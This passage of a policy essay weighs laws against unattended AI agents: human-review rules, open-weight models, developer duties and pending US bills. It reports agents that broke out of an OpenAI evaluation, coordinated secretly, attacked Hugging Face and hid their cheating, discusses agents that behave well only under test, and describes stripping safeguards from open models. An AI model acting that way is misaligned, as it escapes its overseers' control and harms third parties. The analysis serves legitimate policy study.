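National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the output as grounds for discipline. But the statute would apparently also allow a reviewer to corroborate the output from the timecards alone, which would confirm the absences but not reveal the leave. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, required "an independent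 investigation", which would have made this shortcut harder to defend.

SB 947's rule on proof may be its most useful part for a ban on agents. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. Without this rule, an inspector would have to prove that nobody had reviewed the decision. A ban on unattended agents could likewise require the deployer to produce evidence of human review once an inspector has shown that an agent acted.

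SB 947 is much narrower than Article 22, which protects anyone affected by a covered decision. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that the legislature replaced "worker" with "employee" in the bill's provisions on data and notices and removed "deactivation" from the decisions they covered. Proskauer's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For The Workplace* (2026) notes that a bill the governor vetoed in 2025 would have included independent contractors. The new law would therefore probably not help self-employed couriers.

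### Approval in name only

If a rule accepts any human approval, a deployer can comply by paying someone to approve decisions without reviewing them. Two Dutch courts differed on how to treat human involvement in litigation against Uber. Drivers claimed that Uber had deactivated their accounts by automated decision. Uber replied that software only flagged possible fraud, after which a specialised team investigated and two employees had to agree on any deactivation. The first court accepted this account as proof of "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

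The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in 2023, as barristers at Fountain Court explain. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The appeal court wanted evidence that people had carried out the procedure, not just the description of it that the first court had accepted.

The Dutch data protection authority went further in August 2026, when it fined Uber over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in suspensions for suspected fraud and deactivations for low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and plans to appeal, according to CNA's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

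A statute can shorten such disputes by defining human involvement. California's privacy regulations, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, require a reviewer who knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews and analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Even if the delivery company's clerk were well trained and free to refuse any suspension, the clerk would fail this test for not reviewing anything.

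Inspectors would need a way to show that. A high approval rate is weak evidence, because a reviewer should approve nearly everything if the agent is nearly always right. Spending seven seconds per decision is more suspicious, though that might be enough for a very simple one. The most direct evidence would come from planting dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's study. A clerk who did no better than the testers, who stopped 13.6%, would have about a 0.6% chance of stopping at least five of ten planted requests, assuming each is independent. A careful reviewer who catches 90% would almost never stop fewer than five. Inspectors could therefore distinguish the two fairly well with ten planted requests, as long as nobody warned the clerk.

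### Which cases each wording covers

The table applies the four drafts to the cases as described above.

| | Architecture | Sequence length | Authority | Decision type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a breach | Scaffold's code and logs of executed code | Log of actions and interventions | Keys, permissions and account limits, plus proof that nobody approved | Decision records and the reviewer's file |
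| Coding assistant, approvals off | Covers | Covers after 20 actions | Covers | Misses |
| Clerk approving unread | Misses | Misses, unless the rule defines intervention | Misses, unless the rule defines approval | Covers, if the court looks past the click |
| Shop agent supervised by a model | Misses | Covers after 20 actions | Covers | Misses |
| Nightly script | Leaves alone | Leaves alone, unless nights add up | Leaves alone, if only the model's powers count | Leaves alone |
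| Covers wrongly | An assistant whose user checks every line | A long but harmless research run | An agent that can spend only a few dollars | A single model call that rejects a loan |

The authority wording works best in these cases, especially if it uses California's definition of human involvement. The sequence-length wording works nearly as well but needs more definitions, each of which deployers could dispute.

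It is less clear that the shop agent supervised by a model should be banned. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that studies AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that agents act so fast and so often that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The automated check in Anthropic's study also did far better than the human testers. A rule that forbids this kind of supervision but accepts a tired owner's click could make agents more dangerous. But a supervising model may share the agent's blind spots, and one study is limited evidence for a law.

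### Total bans and graded limits

Osogami describes the view of Cohen and colleagues that developers should not be allowed, under any conditions, to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", meaning systems that plan over long periods far better than people. Such an agent might deceive people or remove their oversight because doing so helps it reach its goal. Testing it in the real world could cause irreversible harm, but a test somewhere safe might not reveal the danger, since the agent could recognise the test and behave well until deployment.

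If that is right, it also undermines Osogami's step-by-step limit, because an agent waiting for its chance would build up the same harmless record that he would accept as evidence for allowing longer sequences. The argument is much less persuasive for a shop agent that keeps buying too many chargers. According to Osogami, the only specific test Cohen and colleagues suggest for deciding which agents are too capable is training compute. He objects that agents now gain much of their ability from computation while they run.

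A total ban on unattended agents would be simpler to state. Deployers would have no spending threshold to stay just below, or to evade by splitting one large budget among fifty agents. But the ban would also forbid much harmless work, such as Nuro's overnight research runs, and it would still need a definition of "unattended" that deals with the clerk.

Tsipursky argues for graded limits instead. An assistant that summarises memos would face few requirements, while an agent with access to payroll or industrial systems would need stronger controls, including human approval for high-impact actions. He prefers this to relying mainly on capability bans, such as a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition and performance. He expects developers to spend years disputing what such a threshold means.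 He also says he wants companies to adopt AI faster, and graded limits suit that aim. Osogami's argument is a problem for this approach, because a long series of individually permitted actions can still be dangerous in combination.

Graded limits on authority seem better than a total ban when inspectors have to enforce the rule against ordinary deployers, with a flat prohibition on a short list of powers for unattended agents. The case for a total ban is strongest where nobody can test a system safely, and a rule for such systems would have to bind the developer before release. Under graded limits, the shop's agent could search catalogues, draft orders and place small ones overnight. A large order would wait until morning, and the owner would have to be able to show that someone had read it.

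## Open-weight models and what cannot be recalled after release

Suppose the shop owner ignores a legal spending cap and lets the agent place large orders overnight. If the agent calls a model on its developer's servers, the developer can close the owner's account. If the agent runs on an open-weight model the owner has downloaded instead, the developer can't stop it and probably doesn't know the shop exists.

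### What a developer gives up

By publishing a model's weights, a developer loses four powers over the people who use it:

| Power | The developer serves the model | The user has downloaded the model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch it off for everyone | Existing copies keep working |
| Monitoring | The developer receives every request and can check it for misuse | The developer sees nothing |
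| Account suspension | The developer can refuse a customer | There is no account to suspend |
| Control over modification | The developer decides what customers can change and can improve the safeguards | Anyone with the skill and hardware can alter the model and pass it on |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss as permanent. Supporters of open release largely agree. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

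The same properties attract honest users. A business can keep its data on its own machines, and no supplier can change or discontinue the model it depends on.

A developer still has whatever rights its licence gives it. The research organisation Epoch AI sorts open-weight models into those with unrestricted, restricted and non-commercial licences. A developer could forbid unattended use in the licence and sue people who broke the terms, but it would have to find them first, and the model would keep running in the meantime. A developer that also sells access to its open model keeps all four powers over those customers, but they can leave by downloading a copy.

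### How easily safeguards come off

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and the effects of this training are part of the weights they release. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how well these safeguards withstand tampering. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the FT used free software to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

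Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes* reports that the software's author told the FT people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. These are his own figures, and one person can download many models. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment. Answering one question is much easier than completing a long task, so the test is better evidence about refusals than about what an altered model could do as an agent.

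Deployers don't even have to alter the model themselves. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes a startup in Palo Alto that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". At the end of August, the startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The Chinese developer Z.ai had released the original that same month. A law can bind a startup with a website and an office, but it may not be able to bind many of the people who share altered models for free.

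Some open models refuse so little that nobody needs to alter them. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but not consistently enough to impede the work.

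Training a model to refuse requests is less useful for enforcing a ban on unattended agents than for keeping people from getting weapons advice. An unattended agent's task may be harmless, such as ordering forty chargers, and the model can't reliably tell whether anyone is watching. A developer could train a model to ask for a person's approval every few actions, but anyone who can remove refusals could probably remove that behavior too.

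### Safeguards meant to survive modification

A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and removing the refusal exposes the ability. Developers could instead try to release a model that lacks the ability. Anyone who wanted the ability would then have to train it in, which should take more data, computing and skill than removing a refusal.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The developers' assurances can't establish how long those reductions would hold against a user determined to undo them.

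Research on lasting safeguards is still early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that there "may be promising methods", and pointed to work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. AISI thinks there are workable methods in training, safeguards, auditing and access, and that a combination could meaningfully reduce risk. It also says that no current approach guarantees safety.

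Even a complete success would do little for a ban on unattended agents, because they rely on the same abilities as supervised ones, such as planning, using tools and recovering from errors. A developer may be able to leave out knowledge of viruses without harming a model's bookkeeping, but a model without those shared abilities would be useless for both kinds of agent.

### The lag behind closed models

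In 2026, open models were months behind closed ones, though the exact gap depends on the measure used. If open models were much worse, a ban that reached only closed models would still stop the most capable agents.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model, counting back from each day to the most recent date when the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

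Epoch used a generous test for whether an open model had caught up. It resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required a strictly higher score, the lag would have been six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 is still behind under the strict rule, but a difference this small could be noise, which the 5% rule takes into account.

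Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and developers of closed models don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months instead of Epoch's four. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the companies that run open models for these tests may degrade the models' performance.

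AISI tested only cyber abilities. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking cryptography. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

AISI also ran models through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even at release. This test is closer to unattended work, but AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The simulations also lack active defenders, and a model that stalls may lack either the necessary cyber skill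 or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

Open-weight models had trailed the frontier on cyber capabilities by six to ten months for most of 2025, and the gap seemed to be closing. Newer figures make this less clear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on a cyber index published in October 2026, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on a general index.

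| Measure | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| yaroslavvb, general index, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
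| Epoch AI, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.3, released in August, performs like a leading closed model from January or February. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came later, in April, and made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. AISI says it can't predict from its July result whether open models will make the same jumps.

An open-weight model can be months behind the best closed models and still be good enough for the job. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 for each of six releases. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success. A shop owner who had to switch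 from a closed model to one of these might hardly notice the difference.

### What fits on a home computer

Having the weights is not enough to run a model, because the computer must also hold them in memory. The weights alone need:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters often take 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits cuts the memory to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality.

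| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB |
| 1.05 trillion | 2,100 GB | 525 GB |

A home computer with a 24 GB graphics card could hold the 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, with 9 GB to spare. The largest model in the table would need seven data-centre cards of 80 GB each. These are minimum figures, because the agent's context also takes up memory and grows during a long run.

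Most people who want to use the strongest open models will therefore have to rent machines, which involves a host that the law can reach, or pay someone else to run the model. Paying someone else can be very cheap. AISI calculated from advertised prices that 100 million tokens in its network simulation would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The busier version of the shop's agent, which makes ten model calls at each wake-up, would use that many tokens in about a week, though a different mix of input and output would change the price.

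Smaller models are improving too. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. On its 2026 index, Qwen 3.5 Flash, an Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters, scores 144.9. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, scores 144.7.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 on the same index. It solved about half of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and ran Anthropic's office shop at a loss. A model that fits on a home computer can probably now do work of roughly that standard.

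This comparison is only indirect evidence about agents. The index averages many kinds of tests, the uncertainty ranges of the two models overlap, and a small model may do worse on long tasks than one would expect from its average. Epoch also scored the version of Qwen that Alibaba hosts, and a copy rounded to 4 bits might be weaker. Still, that quality could be good enough for someone sending fraudulent messages, and no developer or host could stop them.

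### The dispute over restricting release

If nobody can recall a model, a legislature might try to stop its release. The American debate over this intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the leading US models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the White House could sanction Chinese developers of open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any of them on its trade blacklist over claims that they had copied American models.

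Nvidia's letter of 24 July, which Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face also signed, argues that open weights lower prices, keep customers from being locked in to one supplier and let more people look for flaws. It adds that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Three days later Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He thinks that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent cyber or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The same objection applies to a ban on unattended agents, since the firms most likely to obey it are those whose agents cause the least concern.

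But Amodei didn't sign the letter. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years.

Most of the disagreement is about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated. He argues that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly, because hospitals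 can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Ding and Anderson describe a case that supports his view. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. These cases are too few to show which side gains more, and the answer may well differ between software, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw quickly, and biology.

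Both sides also have money at stake. Closed developers would gain from closer scrutiny of open models, and critics including the Trump adviser David Sacks say such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own models.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes exempting American developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Any American licensing scheme might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and would include free-speech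 protections either way.

China may be the first to restrict release. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules from October 2026 that would cover models that have at least two trillion parameters, reach 10²⁶ computing operations or rank among the world's top ten. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a seventeenth of the computing threshold. The size threshold is also far above anything that runs at home, since two trillion parameters would need 1,000 GB at 4 bits each. The ranking test could cover a smaller model, but only while it was in the top ten. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba has meanwhile released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

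Testing before release seems easier to defend than a blanket ban when the worry is a specific dangerous ability. As Amodei acknowledges, testing would have to be global, and include China, to work. It would also do very little about unattended agents. The industry proposals that Amodei welcomes would exempt less capable models, probably including a model that can restock a shop. Even a rule that covered every new model would leave the copies people have already downloaded, which are good enough to run the shop's agent and will keep working as long as the owner has a computer.

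## Rules for model developers and for authors of agent software

When the shop's agent calls a model on a developer's servers, it sends the developer its context at every step, including the owner's spending rules, the stock count and the orders so far. Few other outside companies could learn as much about what the agent is doing. But if the owner approves an order, they do so on their own machine, after the model has replied and before the scaffold acts. The developer can see the request for forty chargers and, later, that the order went through, but it can't see whether anyone approved it.

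A ban could still put duties on model developers, since the large ones are few and can afford to comply. It could also forbid people to publish agent software, though many who write it are volunteers who never deal with its users.

### What a developer can do from its servers

| Measure | What the developer learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Nothing, but it gains grounds to close an account | Breaches that nobody detects |
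| Identity checks | Who holds the account | Whether that person is watching the agent |
| Usage monitoring | The text, timing and volume of requests | Whether a person read an order before the scaffold placed it |
| Training the model to stop and ask | That the model asked | Whether a person answered |
| Refusing particular scaffolds | Which software is calling, if the login or the requests reveal it | Homemade scaffolds, and unattended use of permitted ones |

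Identity checks help with attribution but not detection. If an agent defrauds a wholesaler, the developer can tell an investigator whose account it used. But an owner with a verified passport can still leave an agent running unsupervised overnight, and the check won't reveal it.

Monitoring is more promising, and timing is probably the best clue. If the model requests an order at 3 a.m. and the scaffold returns the result two seconds later, probably no one read the request. A ten-minute gap proves much less, since the owner may have been reading or the wholesaler's website may have been slow. Some scaffolds also send their settings to the model. As Bolin explained, Codex sends the model instructions on when to ask for permission, so OpenAI's servers receive them too. A homemade scaffold might leave out this information, and the developer can't check whether the settings it receives are accurate.

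Errors matter a lot when a developer screens many customers. Suppose it has a million, and its monitoring flags 90% of those who run agents unattended and 5% of those who don't. If 2% of customers run agents unattended, the developer will flag 67,000 accounts, and only 27% of them will belong to people who broke the rule. If 25% do, 86% of the flags will be correct, but the developer will have to act against 225,000 paying customers. These numbers are invented, but 25% may be plausible for programmers, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests, though some of those users will still be watching the screen.

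A developer could also train its model to ask before it spends money. In a simple loop this works well, because a reply with a question and no tool request ends the run, and the agent waits. But the developer can't tell who answers. The scaffold could pass the question to another model, or a timer could start the next run, and the text that reaches the developer's servers might look the same as the owner's answer.

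Developers know much more about how an agent is used when they supply the scaffold as well as the model. Anthropic, for example, can count how often users of Claude Code approve a request. A law could regulate the approval settings of such products, and an inspector could check compliance by installing one. The law probably should not require a click for every action, given how poorly the human testers did in Anthropic's study.

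### Anthropic's limits on OpenClaw

A developer can treat agents differently depending on their scaffold, as Anthropic did when it changed its prices in 2026. Its terms barred outside developers from offering a Claude login in their products without approval, according to Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole*, but many OpenClaw users had been connecting their flat-rate subscriptions for months. On 4 April those subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw. Subscribers could still use it with Claude if they paid separately, and The Next Web (2026) reported that some users' costs could rise as much as fiftyfold. InfoWorld noted that nothing changed for customers who used the API, the interface through which programs call a model directly.

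In May Anthropic partly reversed course. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that subscribers would get a monthly credit to spend on outside scaffolds. Code editor maker Zed (2026) explained that the credit would apply from 15 June and would also cover Claude Code run inside an editor such as Zed.

Anthropic stopped selling agents unlimited use at a price meant for people, who consume far less computing, but it never banned OpenClaw. The measure didn't distinguish attended agents from unattended ones. A programmer who read every edit in Zed would use up the credit, while someone who left Claude Code running by itself in a terminal could stay on the ordinary subscription. Anthropic came closest to such a distinction by also charging the credit for a command that runs Claude Code without an interactive session, though a person can watch those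 runs too.

Charging by use may deter hobbyists. But at the higher prices assumed for the shop, an agent that mostly waits would cost $144 over 30 days, which a business could easily justify. Axios also saw a chance for OpenAI to attract Anthropic's heaviest users. If a law bound every seller of model access, owners couldn't escape it by changing sellers, but they could still switch to an open-weight model.

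### The breach at Hugging Face

All these measures deal with customers, but developers also run agents themselves, sometimes in large numbers, to train and test new models. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models had broken out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. Nairametrics reported that they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

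*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, whereas early accounts said they were after the answers to their test. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that they tried to hide their cheating and coordination.

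According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July the company found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had already made the attack public. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the discovery took "nearly two weeks". OpenAI's finding came seven to nine days after the attack, so the office was presumably counting from an earlier point, such as when the agents first got online.

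A ban on deploying unattended agents could easily miss all of this. OpenAI had not released the stronger model, and the agents weren't working for a customer, so there was no account to suspend. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer, so the company that should have noticed a breach of the rules was also committing it. Toh (2026), writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, similarly argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses "behind closed doors".

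A legislature could forbid anyone to *run* an unattended agent, including inside a laboratory, but human approval would take too many people for this kind of work. If each of 1,200 agents took one action a minute, and each approval took seven seconds, OpenAI would need 140 people approving actions at all times. They would be working as fast as the delivery company's clerk and would probably check each action about as carefully. It seems more realistic to require developers to isolate these agents, have outsiders test the isolation, and report quickly when it fails.

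### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require certain companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, and suspend any account or "use pattern" that poses a risk of a serious incident or a violation of law. They would have 15 days to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

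The bill doesn't forbid unattended agents, but it could help enforce a separate law that did. Running one would then be illegal, and developers would need to be able to suspend accounts that showed a pattern of doing so. The department itself, however, can issue orders only after an incident, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. An agent that quietly buys too many chargers would probably never meet that condition.

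The bill might not have covered the July breach, though it sounds like the sort of incident the bill is meant for. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI described the episode as an internal evaluation. The exclusion might not apply, for at least two reasons. First, the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an attack on another company's live systems hardly fits that definition. Second, the breach may not have been a test. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Soham Mehta, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, described it as part of a training run. Training doesn't obviously count as structured testing, though a court might disagree.

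The other conditions are harder to get around. A system is covered only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million and the company offers "such technology" to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI's unreleased model had no customers and no revenue. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, even a model released in January 2026 couldn't be covered before January 2027, and its developer may have replaced it by then. The Department of Homeland Security could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule.

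Lieu and Moran may have written most of the bill before they knew about the incident, since the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would cover an incident that began in internal testing, and reports that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it isn't law by then, someone will have to reintroduce it.

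### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligent systems and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model, or deploy an unreleased one.

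That would have covered the July breach if the agents were in training. If OpenAI was only testing a finished model, coverage would depend on whether running it internally counts as deploying it. But unlike the Kill Switch Act's coverage, the bill's doesn't depend on a model having customers or revenue. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or made inoperative.

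The shop's agent would probably carry on as before, because the pause doesn't stop people from using models already released. The definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on human oversight. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Standard describes the House bill as requiring a system to surpass people in most fields. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. The definition could therefore include a very capable model that a person supervised at every step, but it would exclude a weak agent with a company's bank password.

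People who recklessly break certain provisions could spend up to 20 years in prison. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 a day later. Both went to committee. The Trump administration has issued an executive order ruling out mandatory licensing of new models, so the bill has little chance of becoming law soon, even with a Democratic majority in the House from January.

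Other members of Congress have proposed checking models before release. IBTimes UK's *US Lawmakers Push AI 'Kill Switch' After Horrifying 'Rogue' ChatGPT Incident* describes a House proposal for independent security audits and Senator Mark Warner's proposal for testing by the National Security Agency. Such checks might catch a dangerous model before customers get it, but the July agents did their damage before that stage.

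### Anthropic's proposal and the European code

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework under which a government could block or deter the release of dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described it as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The US government had just shown that it could block access to models with existing powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Commerce Department export controls temporarily cut off access to new Anthropic models that month.

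Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers, including loss of control, and hire independent evaluators. As one option for enforcement, Anthropic suggests an agency that could fine a developer, bar it from deploying further models, or in extreme cases restrict existing ones. To prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court first. It might also have to rely on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, rather than its own view of the danger.

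The framework handles internal use better than the Kill Switch Act does. Developers' six-monthly risk reports would have to cover any substantially riskier models that they use only internally. Developers would also have to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic makes an exception only for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking, not to test whether agents would secretly conspire against it, so that exception might not have excused it from reporting. Congress could borrow this narrower wording. But like the bills, the framework does not cover an ordinary customer who leaves an agent running overnight.

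The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is similar in this respect. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, taking into account how autonomously a model can operate and which tools it can use. It sets no limit on how long a customer's agent may act without a person. An EU regulator could ask a signatory how it has dealt with autonomy, but couldn't use the code to prosecute the shop owner.

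### What open weights leave of developer rules

A shutdown order can't stop a model that has already been downloaded. The developer could obey the order within the hour, and the shop's agent would still run at the next half-hour. In an interview, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued for his bill by citing hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", which are the ones it could shut down.

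The thresholds also exclude some models and developers. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took a little over half of the 10²⁵ operations set as the threshold in both Anthropic's framework and the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill. The Kill Switch Act exempts companies that offer a system only for non-commercial use, and a developer that only publishes weights might not earn enough from them to reach the $500 million threshold.

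Courts could still hold the developer of an open model liable for harm. But Keith reports that lawyers on the panel thought responsibility would be harder to establish when several people have modified the model, or when a user deliberately told the agent to do wrong.

On paper, the Sanders–Casar pause could prohibit someone from fine-tuning a large downloaded model, but inspectors would have to find the computer to enforce it. In practice, rules for developers can control only future releases. To reach agents already running on downloaded weights, a legislature would have to regulate the scaffold, the other piece of software they need.

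### Publishing a scaffold as speech

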